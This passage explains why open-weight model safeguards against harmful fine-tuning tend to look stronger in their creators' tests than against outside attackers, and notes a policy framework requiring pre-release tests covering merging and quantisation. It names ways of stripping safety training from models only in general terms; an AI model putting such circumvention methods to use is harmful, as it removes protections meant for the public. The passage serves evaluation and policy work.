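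The gap can arise even when a defence's creators are honest. They stop looking for attacks when theirs no longer work, and they choose their settings based on the results of those attacks. Outsiders start with the finished defence and have good reason to keep trying. They also have a wider choice of methods. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that some safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning also fail against attacks that involve no training.

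Developers of the most capable open-weight models have rarely published tests of this kind. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, would require such tests before any open release. The tests would also cover changes that involve little or no training, such as merging two models or storing the weights at lower precision.
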